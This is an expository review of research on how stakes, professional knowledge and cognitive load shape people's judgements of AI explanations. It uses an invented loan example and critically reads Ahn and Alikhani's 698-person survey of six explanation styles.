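# How stakes and professional settings affect people's judgements of AI explanations in loan, medical and driving decisions

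## Stakes, professional settings, explanation styles and cognitive load

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of research that tries to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's decisions or recommendations. Many of the most accurate systems learn their own rules from data, and even their engineers can't read those rules directly. A bank may use such a system to sort loan applications, a hospital to look for disease in scans, and a carmaker to drive its cars. The people affected often want to know why the system reached its result, and regulators have begun to require explanations, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues noted in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019).

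Experiments on AI explanations have produced conflicting results, and Ahn and Alikhani (2025) list several in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. Detailed explanations of medical diagnoses raised people's trust in some studies, but in another they led people to rely too heavily on the AI. Comparison-based explanations improved decisions when people judged emotions, but elsewhere they failed to align trust with the AI's performance. Ahn and Alikhani suspected that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the kind of decision and the kind of reader, and they surveyed 698 people to test this. Two features of a decision recur in this work: its stakes, or how much the outcome matters, and how much expert knowledge a person needs to reason about it.

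### One loan refusal in six styles

Suppose Dana asks her bank for a $15,000 loan to repair a roof. She earns $34,000 a year, has held her job for eight months and has a credit score of 640 (a number lenders use to summarize how reliably someone repays debts). The bank's system gives one point for every $1,000 of income, one for every 10 points of credit score and one for every two months in the current job. It approves anyone who reaches 110 points. Dana gets 34 + 64 + 4 = 102, so the bank refuses the loan.

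Dana, her bank and its rule are invented, and a real system would be far more complicated. The rule lets readers check that each explanation below is true. The table uses the six explanation styles that Ahn and Alikhani compared, but the wording is invented.

| Style | What the bank tells Dana | Whom it compares her with |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "We refused your loan because you earn $34,000, your credit score is 640 and you have held your job for eight months." | Nobody |
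| Counterfactual | "You would have got the loan if you had held your job for two years." | Herself, in a hypothetical situation |
| Contrastive, other person | "Another applicant got the loan. She has your income and your credit score, but she has held her job for two years." | Someone with the opposite outcome |
| Contrastive, own past | "We approved the same loan for you three years ago. Your income and credit score were the same, but you had held your job for three years." | Herself, when she had the opposite outcome |
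| Case-based, short | "We also refused another applicant who had held his job for only eight months." | Someone with the same outcome |
| Case-based, full | "We also refused an applicant who earns $33,000, has a credit score of 650 and has held his job for eight months." | Someone with the same outcome |

Ahn and Alikhani label the short case-based version "hetero" and the full one "homo".

The styles also differ in how much Dana learns. The complete and the full case-based versions cover all three factors. The other four name a single cause, here the time in her job, but the bank could have picked another. An income of $42,000 or a credit score of 720 would also have brought her to 110. All three counterfactual statements are true, and a bank that gives Dana only one in effect chooses what she will try to change.

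Ahn and Alikhani compare this choice to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics. Whether a short explanation works depends on what the reader already believes. If Dana thinks banks care about steady work, the precise answer will satisfy her, but if she thinks income decides everything, it will look wrong. The full list is less risky, though it may give her more than she can use.

Feature-based explanations, another common style not in the table, show how much each input counted towards the output. Dana's could be a bar chart with bars of 34, 64 and 4 points. Researchers use different names for these styles. In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, a study of 271 prospective physicians, Herm (2023) calls a feature-based display a "why" explanation and a counterfactual a "how-to" explanation. Herm reserves "contrastive" for an explanation of why the system did not give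 some other answer, which need not involve a second person.

### Stakes for whom

Ahn and Alikhani call a decision high-stakes when it has significant consequences, but their definition doesn't specify for whom. The loan refusal is serious for Dana, the decision subject, whose roof leaks. It may matter little to a loan officer with forty files on her desk, unless the bank ties her pay to how her loans turn out. One bad loan of $15,000 hardly affects the bank, but applying a faulty rule to every applicant could seriously harm it. In medicine, the patient suffers the consequences of a missed disease, and the doctor may face the complaint. On the road, the worst consequences may fall on a pedestrian who never chose to use the AI.

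People in these positions also use explanations differently. Arya and colleagues work through a loan like Dana's. The loan officer wants to check the system's recommendation, perhaps by looking at similar applicants whom the bank approved. The refused applicant wants to know a few factors she could change. A bank executive cares less about any single applicant than about whether the system is reasonable in general. These pairings come from reasoning about each person's task, but they are a reason to be careful with any claim that "high stakes" call for one particular style, since the same refusal has different stakes for the officer and for Dana.

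### Professional settings and time pressure

The phrase "professional setting" can mean that a decision requires expert knowledge, that the person using the AI is an expert, or that this person must answer to an employer or a regulator. These conditions often occur together, but not always. A patient reading an AI's account of her own heart scan faces a task that requires expert knowledge, but she is not a professional user, meaning someone who uses the AI as part of a job. A cardiologist looking at her own scan at home has the knowledge but answers to no one. A newly hired loan clerk answers to a manager before he knows much about credit.

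Ahn and Alikhani use "professional" to refer to the knowledge a scenario demands, and the people who judged their scenarios were members of the public. Doctors might react differently to the same diagnosis, because they already have the knowledge that other people would need to find the scenario easier. Accountability could also matter, separately from knowledge. A loan officer who must justify a refusal to an auditor can use a complete record of reasons even if she needed only one of them to decide.

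Time pressure, or how quickly someone must decide, is also distinct from stakes. A mortgage decision has high stakes for the borrower but can take weeks. When a navigation system proposes a turn, the driver has only a few seconds to decide, even though a wrong turn may add only five minutes to the trip. An emergency combines danger with time pressure, so a researcher who compares an emergency with a calm drive changes both at once. If passengers want shorter explanations in the emergency, the researcher cannot tell whether danger or time pressure is responsible.

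### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory underlies much of the reasoning about why stakes or expertise should change what people want from an explanation. The educational psychologist John Sweller first set the theory out in full in 1988. Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. According to *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019), the theory starts from the idea that working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time, and only briefly. These limits don't apply to material already stored in long-term memory, because it returns to working memory as one organised unit. In the paper's example, a fluent reader takes in the printed word "characteristics" as a single item, while someone learning to read English must put together a long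 row of squiggles.

Intrinsic load is the mental effort that comes from the difficulty of the material. It depends on how many elements a person has to consider together and on what that person already knows. Dana must work out what a credit score is and how it combines with her income and her months at work. An experienced loan officer may see one familiar pattern, a modest earner in a new job. The same sentence therefore puts a different intrinsic load on each of them, which cannot be judged from the text alone. Intrinsic load changes only when the content or the reader's knowledge changes.

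Extraneous load comes from how material is presented. If the bank puts its reasons in a letter and the definitions on a website, Dana has to go back and forth between them, and that effort teaches her nothing about her loan. Designers can remove this load. Cars that talk to their passengers can create a similar problem, because spoken words vanish and the listener must hold them in memory while making sense of them. Sweller and colleagues report experiments in which learners did better with short pieces of sound and pictures than with visual material alone, and worse when the pieces were long.

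The remaining kind, germane load, is the effort of understanding and learning. An example would be Dana's attempt to see how more time in her job would have changed the result.

The theory also predicts that experts and novices need different help. Worked examples, which show every step of a solution, help beginners. As learners gain knowledge, this benefit gradually disappears and can become a disadvantage, because they have to process what they already know. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. If it carries over to AI, a complete explanation that teaches Dana how lending works could slow down an experienced loan officer. But the evidence comes from teaching, where the aim is to learn, whereas the officer is trying to judge an application correctly. She may need to see even familiar facts to catch an error by the AI.

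### How researchers measure load

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask people to rate how much mental effort they put in, using a scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. According to Sweller and colleagues, the scale picks up small differences and compares well with physiological measures, but researchers have altered it freely. Some ask about difficulty instead of effort, some offer five or seven answers instead of nine, and some ask once at the end instead of after every task. A single rating at the end comes out higher than the average of ratings taken along the way. An overall rating also combines intrinsic and extraneous load, so researchers cannot tell from it whether the facts were hard or the layout was bad.

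The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, divides the question up. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s for people who operate machines, in aircraft cockpits for instance. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, describe the full procedure. A person rates each scale from 0 to 100. She also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that added more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight *w*, and with *r* for the rating, the score is

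TLX = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Suppose a loan officer rates mental demand at 80, effort at 70, temporal demand at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 0. If the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, her score is 970 / 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, known as the raw TLX, which for her would be 280 / 6, or about 47. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found a similar gap, 65 against 52, among seven people who completed the full version. Their study had only 20 complete responses in all, too few to establish how common such gaps are. Hart's review of 29 comparisons found the raw version sometimes more sensitive than the original, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. A raw score from one experiment and a weighted score from another are not directly comparable.

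A more basic weakness of the six scales for studies of explanations is that none of them separates hard content from poor presentation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations of an optimisation task lowered people's mental demand and effort, but the three formats did not differ significantly on the raw index or any of its scales. This result would be expected if format made no difference, but it could also arise if one format was easier to read and another had simpler content. *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) gives a similar reason for preferring a questionnaire with separate items for intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer care, instead narrows the concept, treating load as mental demand and stress.

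Eye tracking measures cognitive load without asking people about it, by recording pupil size, blink rate and how long their gaze rests on one spot. Herm regards such measures as complementary to ratings, because they capture effort that people are not aware of. However, Sweller and colleagues cite a study in which pupil size rose with load in young adults but not in old ones, which is a problem for testing explanations on bank customers of all ages. Another method gives people a second task, such as tapping a rhythm with one foot, and measures how much their performance on it drops, although the second task itself adds load.

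### Is germane load a separate kind?

Cognitive load theory began with only intrinsic and extraneous load, and researchers added germane load later (Young and Sewell, 2015, *Applying cognitive load theory to medical education*). In 1998, Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas treated germane load as a part of the total that takes the place of extraneous load. For example, if a clearer layout saved a reader from searching for definitions, she would spend the same effort on understanding. The total should then stay constant when extraneous load falls, but many experiments found that the total fell too. Sweller and colleagues therefore now define germane load as the share of working memory that a person devotes to the intrinsic difficulty of the task, and say it adds no load of its own.

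Slava Kalyuga went further, in a passage quoted in *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, arguing that germane load as traditionally understood cannot be distinguished from intrinsic load and may be redundant. A January 2026 paper, *Evidence-based teaching*, still counts germane load as part of the total, and as the part that should be largest. Koerber and Park (2026), in *When arousal meets cognitive load*, keep the questionnaire scale but reinterpret it as "germane processing", which they measure by asking people how well they concentrated and whether they had good strategies.

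The dispute affects how one reads a survey, because high intrinsic or extraneous load is undesirable, while high germane load is desirable. Ahn and Alikhani measure germane load by asking how far an explanation improved the person's understanding of the decision. Answers to that question are hard to distinguish from ratings of how understandable the explanation was, which are one form of perceived value. If the two scores rise together, this may be due more to the similar wording of the questions than to working memory.

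### Miller's thesis

Most designers of AI explanations had relied on their own sense of what a good one looks like. The computer scientist Tim Miller objected to this, and in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Two of his conclusions shaped much of the later research. The first is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. The second is that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the full set of causes, and they are good at picking out one or two, though biases affect which ones they pick.

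On this view, the bank should find out what Dana had expected and name the difference, rather than recite all three of her numbers. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that this is also easier, because answering a contrastive question requires knowing only where two cases differ. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds that contrasts take less mental effort for both the person asking and the person answering. In terms of load theory, Dana has fewer elements to hold in mind.

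The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive, and argued that traditional theories could deal with contrasts anyway. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports this objection but still considers contrasts worth pursuing, since a statement about one case is simpler to produce than a complete account of a system.

In practice, the bank does not know Dana's foil. She may be thinking of a neighbour who got a loan, her own loan three years ago, or what she should do next, and each calls for a different row of the table. In conversation she could clear this up by asking again, and Miller stresses that explanation is social and normally part of an exchange. A one-page refusal letter allows no exchange, so findings about how people explain things to each other may not transfer to it. If Dana suspects that the bank has treated her unfairly, a single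 well-chosen cause could also look like an evasion.

### Two rival expectations about high stakes

High stakes may make people want more detail, because someone with a lot to lose has a reason to study the decision, look for errors and consider what to do next, and will accept some effort to do so. Koerber and Park offer indirect support from an experiment in which 120 students had to find the one colour word printed in its own colour among many distractors. Students who felt closer to an ideal level of alertness, neither drained nor tense, also reported more germane processing. However, the experiment did not vary the stakes, and both measures were self-reports. Koerber and Park also follow an older idea that activation helps only up to a point, beyond which it disturbs concentration. A worrying diagnosis could well push a patient past that point.

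The rival expectation is that people with a lot at stake want less explanation, because they are already burdened. Sweller and colleagues describe research in which stress, emotions and uncertainty compete with the task for working memory. A patient who has just learned that she may have a serious heart condition would then have less capacity left for a list of twelve risk factors, however much she cares about the answer. But Sweller and colleagues consider stress part of the task for professionals such as doctors, who must often decide under stress and with incomplete information, so training should prepare them to handle it. Stress might therefore burden a frightened patient more than a doctor reading the same output.

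People may also want explanations that they can't use. Dana may ask for every reason her loan was refused, rate the complete list highest and remember only her credit score the next day. In a survey of preferences, she would count as favouring more detail. To find out whether the list had overloaded her, a researcher would have to test what she understood or look at what she did next.

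## A survey of 698 people: motivation, ability and cognitive load in six AI decisions

High stakes may make people want more explanation or less, depending partly on their motivation, ability and cognitive load. A loan applicant may strongly want to know why the bank refused her but lack the time or knowledge to follow the reasons. Ahn, Alikhani and their co-authors Yu-Ru Lin and Eunjeong Cheon asked members of the public about these three factors in six imagined situations, then had them judge six explanations of the AI's decision. The answers differed clearly between situations, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference was due to stakes.

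### Participants and procedure

The researchers recruited participants in three rounds between January and April 2022 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to be adults who lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. One round sought people aged 55 and over, who seldom use such websites, and this group made up 23% of the final sample. Just over half of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree. The median participant took 11.6 minutes, which comes to about $1.50 at the base rate of $7.74 an hour. The last round ended seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so probably few participants had ever asked an AI system to explain its output.

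Ahn and Alikhani kept 698 of the 839 participants. They dropped people who had changed the default order of the overall preference ranking only once, which suggests carelessness. They also dropped anyone who had ranked the six explanations in the same order on all five measures of perceived value. Someone clicking through the survey might do this, but so might a careful person who finds the clearest explanation also the most useful and the most trustworthy. Excluding everyone who did so may make the five measures look more distinct than they are for the general public.

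Participants answered questions about themselves and then each read one randomly chosen scenario. After rating the situation and their own state of mind on five-point scales, they saw the six explanations in random order and ranked them. The survey therefore compares explanation styles within the same person, but scenarios between different groups of about 116 people.

Before starting, the researchers calculated that they needed 106 people per scenario to detect a medium-sized difference at the usual significance level of 0.05. They later used a stricter level of 0.0083 for pairwise comparisons, which made them more likely to miss real differences with groups of this size. The lack of a significant difference between two scenarios is therefore weak evidence that people saw them alike.

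### The six scenarios

The table lists the situations and the levels Ahn and Alikhani assigned to them in advance. "Knowledge" is how much professional knowledge the situation demands, and "urgency" is how soon the person must act.

| Scenario | What the AI told the participant | Stakes | Knowledge | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused | A screening system has rejected your loan application | High | Middle | High |
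| Bad medical result | You are at risk of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and should see your doctor | High | High | High |
| Good medical result | Your dizziness and chest pain were temporary, and no disease is behind them | Middle | High | Middle |
| Late arrival | You will arrive 20 minutes later than usual, on the way to an important meeting | Middle | Middle | High |
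| Unwelcome films | You might like these dramas (you prefer science fiction and action) | Low | Low | Low |
| Welcome films | You might like these science fiction films (you love them) | Low | Low | Low |

Participants' ratings broadly agreed with these levels. They rated the refused loan, the bad medical result and the late arrival as higher in stakes and more urgent than either film scenario, and both medical results as requiring more professional knowledge than the films. The researchers compared the ratings using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than another's. Each difference had a probability below 0.001 of arising by chance if the groups did not really differ.

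However, film suggestions on a streaming service are an easy baseline, since almost any decision matters more. These tests do not confirm the smaller differences in the table, such as the one between high and middle stakes.

The middle rating for the good medical result is also questionable. Ahn and Alikhani justify it on the grounds that the outcome is favourable for the patient, but that describes how welcome the news is. The patient has chest pain, and if the AI mistakenly finds no problem, she may stay at home with a failing heart, whereas a mistaken warning would lead to a visit to the doctor and some worry. If stakes mean how much the outcome matters to the person the decision is about, the good result could deserve the same label as the bad one, or a higher one.

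### Motivation, opportunity and ability

To describe participants' state of mind, the survey borrows a model from marketing. MacInnis, Moorman and Jaworski (1991), in *Enhancing and Measuring Consumers' Motivation, Opportunity, and Ability to Process Brand Information*, set out how the features of an advertisement can lead people to process its information more deeply. In their model, how deeply a person processes an advertisement depends on three conditions:

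- Motivation is her desire or readiness to process the information.
- Opportunity is the extent to which she can attend to it without distraction or lack of time.
- Ability is her skill in interpreting it, which requires that she has the relevant knowledge and brings it to mind.

A lack of any one of these factors can undermine the others. MacInnis and colleagues note that even when a purchase matters a great deal to people, they may process the information poorly because they can't make sense of it. A frightened heart patient could likewise be eager to read every line of her result but unsure what a cholesterol level means. High stakes can therefore raise her motivation while a high knowledge demand lowers her ability.

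According to MacInnis and colleagues, deeper processing makes attitudes last longer, but whether those attitudes are favourable depends on how convincing the message is and whether the reader opposed it from the start. Under this model, then, motivated people will not necessarily like an explanation more. An applicant who studies her refusal letter closely may notice how weak its reasons are.

The survey measures each condition with a single question. Participants said how necessary they felt it was to think about and investigate the reasons for the decision, whether they had enough time to do so, and whether they had the knowledge to understand the information the AI had used about them. The question about time covers only half of what MacInnis and colleagues mean by opportunity. It leaves out distraction, which could matter more than time to a driver who has to watch the road. Participants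 answered before they saw any explanation, so the explanations could not have affected their answers.

### Differences between the scenarios

Participants reported more motivation in the loan refusal and the bad medical result than in either film scenario, again with p-values below 0.001 for every pair. This fits the expectation that people with a lot to lose will want to study a decision. But participants were reporting how strongly they felt they ought to investigate a hypothetical decision, and the survey gave them nothing to look into beyond the explanations that everyone would see next.

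Participants felt less able to understand the information in both medical scenarios than in almost all the others. They were more likely to feel they had too little time to think through the decision in the late-arrival scenario, which is unsurprising because they were to imagine already driving to a meeting.

People also differed for reasons unrelated to the scenario. Ahn and Alikhani examined this with structural equation modelling, which estimates many links between variables at once. They report each link as a standardized path coefficient. A coefficient of 0.10 means that when one variable rises by one standard deviation, the other rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, with the rest of the model held constant. People who described their decisions as logical and systematic reported slightly more motivation (0.07), opportunity (0.12) and ability (0.07). People who put off important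 decisions reported less ability (−0.11). These links are weak, and each decision-making style was measured with only one question.

### Harder to sort through, better for understanding

Participants also ranked the explanations on two kinds of cognitive load. For extraneous load, the effort caused by presentation, they judged how difficult it was to tell important from unimportant information in each explanation. For germane load, the effort of understanding, they judged how much each explanation improved their understanding of why they had received the decision. Ahn and Alikhani converted the ranks into scores on which higher is always better, so a low extraneous score means that the important information was hard to pick out.

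Participants found complete explanations harder to sort through than four of the other five styles, but rated them highest for understanding. The full case-based explanation, which covers as many factors and adds another customer, was also hard to sort through. The short styles were easier, including the counterfactual, which contained the least information, but this ease did not lead participants to say that they understood the decision better.

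These results come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares answers given by the same person. The researchers corrected their significance level for only six comparisons, although six styles form 15 pairs. Correcting for all 15 would set the threshold at about 0.0033 (0.05 divided by 15), and the reported p-values, all below 0.001, would still be significant.

The sample loan explanations show the difference in sorting. The complete explanation lists the applicant's payment history, credit score, existing credit, bank balance, employment, income, sex, marital status and rent. Several of these facts are in her favour, so she has to work out which ones counted against her. She learns from the counterfactual that she would have got the loan with a job paying more than $40,000 a year. This gives her almost nothing to sort, so the survey's question about sorting was bound to favour the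 counterfactual. A question about how tiring or confusing each text was might have produced a smaller gap.

Ranks are also relative, so one explanation has to come last even if all six are easy. The complete explanation was among the hardest to sort through, but the ranking doesn't show whether it was hard in absolute terms or overloaded anyone. The format could also have helped the complete explanation on understanding, because participants who had read nine facts about an applicant could see what a one-sentence explanation left out. A real applicant who receives only that sentence can't know what is missing, and she might feel that she fully understands the refusal.

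The survey recorded only participants' impressions and did not measure how well they understood the decisions. Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge this and recommend that later researchers also measure accuracy, speed and the ability to make informed decisions with an explanation.

### One question for each kind of load

Psychologists who measure cognitive load have for some time criticised measuring it with a single question. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, point out that a researcher who asks only one question cannot separate real differences between people from measurement error. *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* adds that asking several questions about each kind of load might also distinguish the kinds more clearly.

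The survey's question about sorting has a precedent in an earlier questionnaire, described by Klepsch and colleagues, that asked learners how easily they could distinguish important from unimportant information. That questionnaire combined this with questions about finding the information and navigating the material. On its own, the sorting question measures only one part of what makes a presentation burdensome, so an explanation in tiny print or clumsy sentences could still score well on it.

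Klepsch and colleagues developed two alternatives. The first was a questionnaire with two or three items for each kind of load, which they found reliable after a revision. The second was to teach people the difference between the three kinds before asking for ratings, which looked promising but which they judged too laborious for large studies. Either method would have shown whether Ahn and Alikhani's participants could distinguish the effort of reading an explanation from the effort of understanding it.

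Random error distorts the survey's averages less than its path coefficients. Careless answers largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, so the broad result that complete explanations were hard to sort and good for understanding is fairly safe. But random error in a question usually weakens its apparent link with everything else, so a path coefficient close to zero may mean that the two variables are unrelated or that the question measured one of them badly.

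### Were the differences due to stakes?

Because participants were randomly assigned to scenarios, the differences between groups probably came from the scenarios rather than from the kinds of people who read them. But random assignment can't be used to determine which feature of a scenario was responsible. The refused loan and the unwelcome films differ in their stakes, but also in their urgency, the knowledge they require and whether they are about money.

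These features rise and fall together closely in the table of scenarios. If low, middle and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation across the six scenarios is about 0.91 for stakes and urgency and 0.75 for stakes and knowledge, where 1 is the maximum. With only six scenarios, no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

Both high-stakes scenarios also involve bad news, which makes it hard to separate the effect of stakes from the effect of an unwelcome outcome. People tend to ask why when something has gone wrong. A refused applicant may feel she has to investigate because the bank turned her down, whatever the size of the loan. Ahn and Alikhani's film scenarios have the same levels on all three features, so they do separate good news from bad. But a list of dramas is a very mild disappointment, and we can learn little from reactions to it about how people respond to a refusal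 or a diagnosis.

The survey's clearest result about the effect of context is that participants felt less able in both medical scenarios, whether the result was good or bad. The good result comes closest to separating knowledge demand from stakes, because it requires as much medical knowledge as the bad one but the researchers rated its stakes and urgency lower. Participants' low confidence therefore seems to have come from the medical content rather than the alarming news.

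The motivation results are harder to interpret. The reported tests compare the refused loan and the bad medical result with the films, but not with the good medical result. If motivation had been lower for the good result than for the bad one, medical content could not have been the whole explanation. Even that comparison could not have separated the effects of stakes, urgency and bad news, because all three differ between the two results.

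The late-arrival scenario is easy to misread as evidence about autonomous driving, which Ahn and Alikhani mention among the contexts they have in mind. In the scenario, an app predicts a 20-minute delay, but the participant does the driving and no one is in danger. The researchers designed it as a medium-stakes case, but in their results they group it with the loan refusal and the bad diagnosis as high-stakes and time-sensitive. It provides some evidence about people in a hurry, but none about how passengers would judge a self-driving car's explanation of an emergency stop.

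The explanations also differed between scenarios. The complete loan explanation told the applicant, among other things, that she was a single woman, and some readers may have taken this as a sign of discrimination. This would lower the ratings of complete explanations in the loan scenario even if stakes had no effect.

A cleaner test would keep one scenario and change only the stakes. Half the participants might read that Dana, the invented loan applicant, wanted $15,000 to repair a leaking roof, and the other half that she wanted the same sum for a garden studio. The refusal and its explanations would be identical. However, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) warn in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that changing one detail of a scenario often changes what people believe about other details. In their example, calling a country a democracy changes where people think it is. Readers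 might likewise assume that an applicant who wants a studio is richer than one who needs a roof repaired. The researcher would have to state the same income and savings for Dana in both versions, and check afterwards what participants had assumed about her.

### Two readings of the difficulty scores

Ahn and Alikhani interpret the survey's measure of intrinsic load, the effort caused by the difficulty of the material itself, in two opposite ways. Participants answered one question about how difficult the information in all six explanations was to understand, so a higher answer should mean harder material. But Ahn and Alikhani say that higher values stand for more manageable complexity, and they conclude that people found the material manageable because the average was above 3.5 out of 5 in every scenario. In the path analysis, they treat higher values as higher load.

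The table shows what the main results would mean under each reading. The scenario coefficients are relative to a baseline, apparently the welcome films.

| Result | If higher means easier | If higher means harder |
|---|---|---|
| Average above 3.5 in all six scenarios | People found the material manageable | People found even film suggestions fairly difficult |
| Positive coefficients for the bad medical result (0.11), the good medical result (0.18) and the late arrival (0.17) | This material was easier than the baseline | This material was harder than the baseline |
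| Positive link with preferring the counterfactual (0.06) | Counterfactuals appeal more to people who find the material easy | Counterfactuals appeal more to people who find it hard |
| Negative link with preferring the full case-based explanation (−0.11) | Detailed comparisons appeal more to people who find the material hard | Detailed comparisons appeal more to people who find it easy |

Neither reading of the scale fits all the results. The averages make more sense if higher means easier, because people are unlikely to have struggled to understand why a streaming service had suggested a film. But the path coefficients make more sense if higher means harder, because participants felt less able to deal with medical information, and it would be odd if they had also found it easier than film suggestions. The researchers may have reversed the scale for only one analysis, which would make both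 of their interpretations correct, but the paper does not describe doing this. The paper is also inconsistent about which scenarios had high intrinsic load. In one place it lists the refused loan with the two medical results, and in another it lists the late arrival instead of the loan.

A designer would draw opposite conclusions from the two readings. If higher scores mean harder, a patient who struggles with her result might do better with a short statement of what would have changed it, but if they mean easier, she might prefer a detailed comparison with a similar patient. The effect on preference for counterfactuals is tiny under either reading, and too small to guide the choice of explanation for a heart patient. The good medical result's estimated effect on that preference through difficulty is the product of the two coefficients, 0.18 × 0.06, or about 0.01.

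The results for perceived ability have a similar problem. For the counterfactual, Ahn and Alikhani report coefficients of −0.09 for being understandable and −0.07 for being sufficiently detailed, and write that people with higher ability valued it more. For the short case-based explanation, they report a coefficient of −0.10 for usefulness, but write that people with lower ability valued it more. All three coefficients are negative, so the two statements conflict unless the coding changed between them. Elsewhere in the paper, a higher score means more ability; for example, people who avoid decisions score lower. If the same coding applies here, participants who felt less able were more likely to rank the counterfactual among the most understandable explanations.

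## Which explanations the 698 people preferred in each decision

Besides measuring cognitive load, Ahn and Alikhani asked participants to rank the six explanations on five measures of perceived value: whether the explanation was detailed and complete enough, whether it made the decision understandable, whether it was useful for working out what to do next, whether they would trust it enough to act on the decision, and which one they preferred overall. On average across the six scenarios, the complete explanation ranked first on every measure and the short case-based one ranked last. The counterfactual ranked second to last for detail and understandability, and the full case-based explanation ranked second to last for trust and usefulness.

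This order fits poorly with Miller's thesis that people want explanations to be contrastive and selective, because the complete explanation is neither. But in three of the scenarios, people liked a shorter comparison at least as much as the complete explanation.

### Why the complete explanation led overall

A full list of factors is safer when readers disagree about what matters, because most of them will find the factor they care about in it. Participants also wrote that the complete explanation helped them form "a big picture" of the decision.

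The survey's design also favoured complete explanations. One measure asked whether an explanation was detailed and complete, which is almost the definition of the style, so ranking first on that measure means little. That objection doesn't apply to trust or usefulness. The complete explanations were also quick to read. The one for the refused loan has only about 60 words, whereas a real credit model may use hundreds of inputs, and people could easily prefer one good sentence to a list of them all.

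The short case-based explanation may have ranked last because it left out the reason for the decision, rather than because people dislike comparisons. In the loan example, it compares the applicant to another refused customer, who has a credit score 150 points lower, owes $1,000 more and is single. It doesn't mention that the applicant has no job, which is the reason the other five versions give or imply. A short case-based explanation that named the shared cause, as the invented one for Dana does, might have ranked higher.

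### The refused loan

The table shows the styles that did best in the three scenarios where the complete explanation had serious competition.

| Scenario | Highest-rated styles | What the shorter versions told the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refused | Counterfactual; contrastive, other person | You could have had the loan "if you had been employed with an annual income more than 40,000"; an approved customer "was employed with an annual income of 32,500 more than you" |
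| Bad medical result | Complete; contrastive, other person | You are at risk because "you have high cholesterol and blood pressure between 90-145", in contrast to another user who was not at risk |
| Late arrival | Complete; contrastive, own past | You will be late because "there was heavy snow last night", while your usual trips "happened without snow with good traffic flow" |

People preferred other styles to the complete explanation only in the loan scenario. Ahn and Alikhani suggest that the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved customer work well when the only outcomes are winning and losing. The obvious alternative to a refusal is approval, so the bank hardly needs to guess what the applicant wanted.

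High stakes alone can't explain these preferences, because the bad medical result was also labelled high-stakes and the counterfactual explanation was not among the most preferred there. Actionability, or whether an explanation points to something the reader can change, may explain them better. Participants described both of the most preferred loan styles as actionable, and one wrote of being able to "take away something from and apply it to my life".

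Actionability can matter even when almost nothing is at stake. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025, *From Facts to Foils*) showed 17 people six puzzling scenes in an automated home or office, such as a speaker that was unexpectedly on. Participants ranked a plain causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation at all. They preferred counterfactuals more strongly when the counterfactual named something a person could change, and when they wanted to change the situation. However, the researchers recruited their few participants through personal contacts, and their description of the scenes is confusing. Their example of an actionable counterfactual involves a door that stays locked because it is before 8:30, but nobody can change the time.

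The unwelcome outcome is another possible cause. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, compared counterfactuals with lists of the most important factors for online advertisements and loan decisions. Counterfactuals were generally unpopular, but less so after a negative decision such as a refused loan. The researchers had predicted this for two reasons. People would rather think about what did or could happen than about what did not, and a counterfactual about a refusal describes an approval. People also want to avoid repeating a bad outcome, and a counterfactual tells them how they could have avoided it. But the bad medical result, the late arrival and the unwelcome films were also bad outcomes, so a bad outcome alone is not enough to make people prefer the counterfactual over the other explanations.

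Participants probably preferred the short loan explanations partly because they matched what people already believed. In written comments at the end of the survey, 135 people named features of their scenario. In the loan scenario, employment and annual income each came up 17 times, and one person wrote that "there is no other reason that matters". The two most popular explanations gave these reasons. Someone who already thinks that unemployment alone decides the outcome has no use for the other facts in the complete explanation.

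Beliefs do not fully explain these preferences. The comparison with the applicant's own past also mentioned her job and income, but it was not among the most popular explanations. It described how she got a loan two years ago, when she was earning more than $40,000. That comparison covers what she has lost, whereas the counterfactual gives her a target and the comparison with an approved customer shows what a successful application looks like now. Actionability fits this difference better than stakes or beliefs do, although a job paying $40,000 is hard to reach for someone out of work.

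A test could hold the stakes constant and change only the factor in the explanation. The bank might tell Dana either that she would have got her loan if she had been in her job for two years, or that she would have got it if she had been ten years younger. Both are counterfactuals about the same refusal, but she can act only on the one about her job.

### The bad medical result

When the AI warned of a heart problem, people liked a comparison with a healthy user about as much as the complete explanation. Most people don't know whether a blood pressure of "90-145" is alarming. The healthy user's figures give them something to compare it with, perhaps more directly than a longer list of their own figures would.

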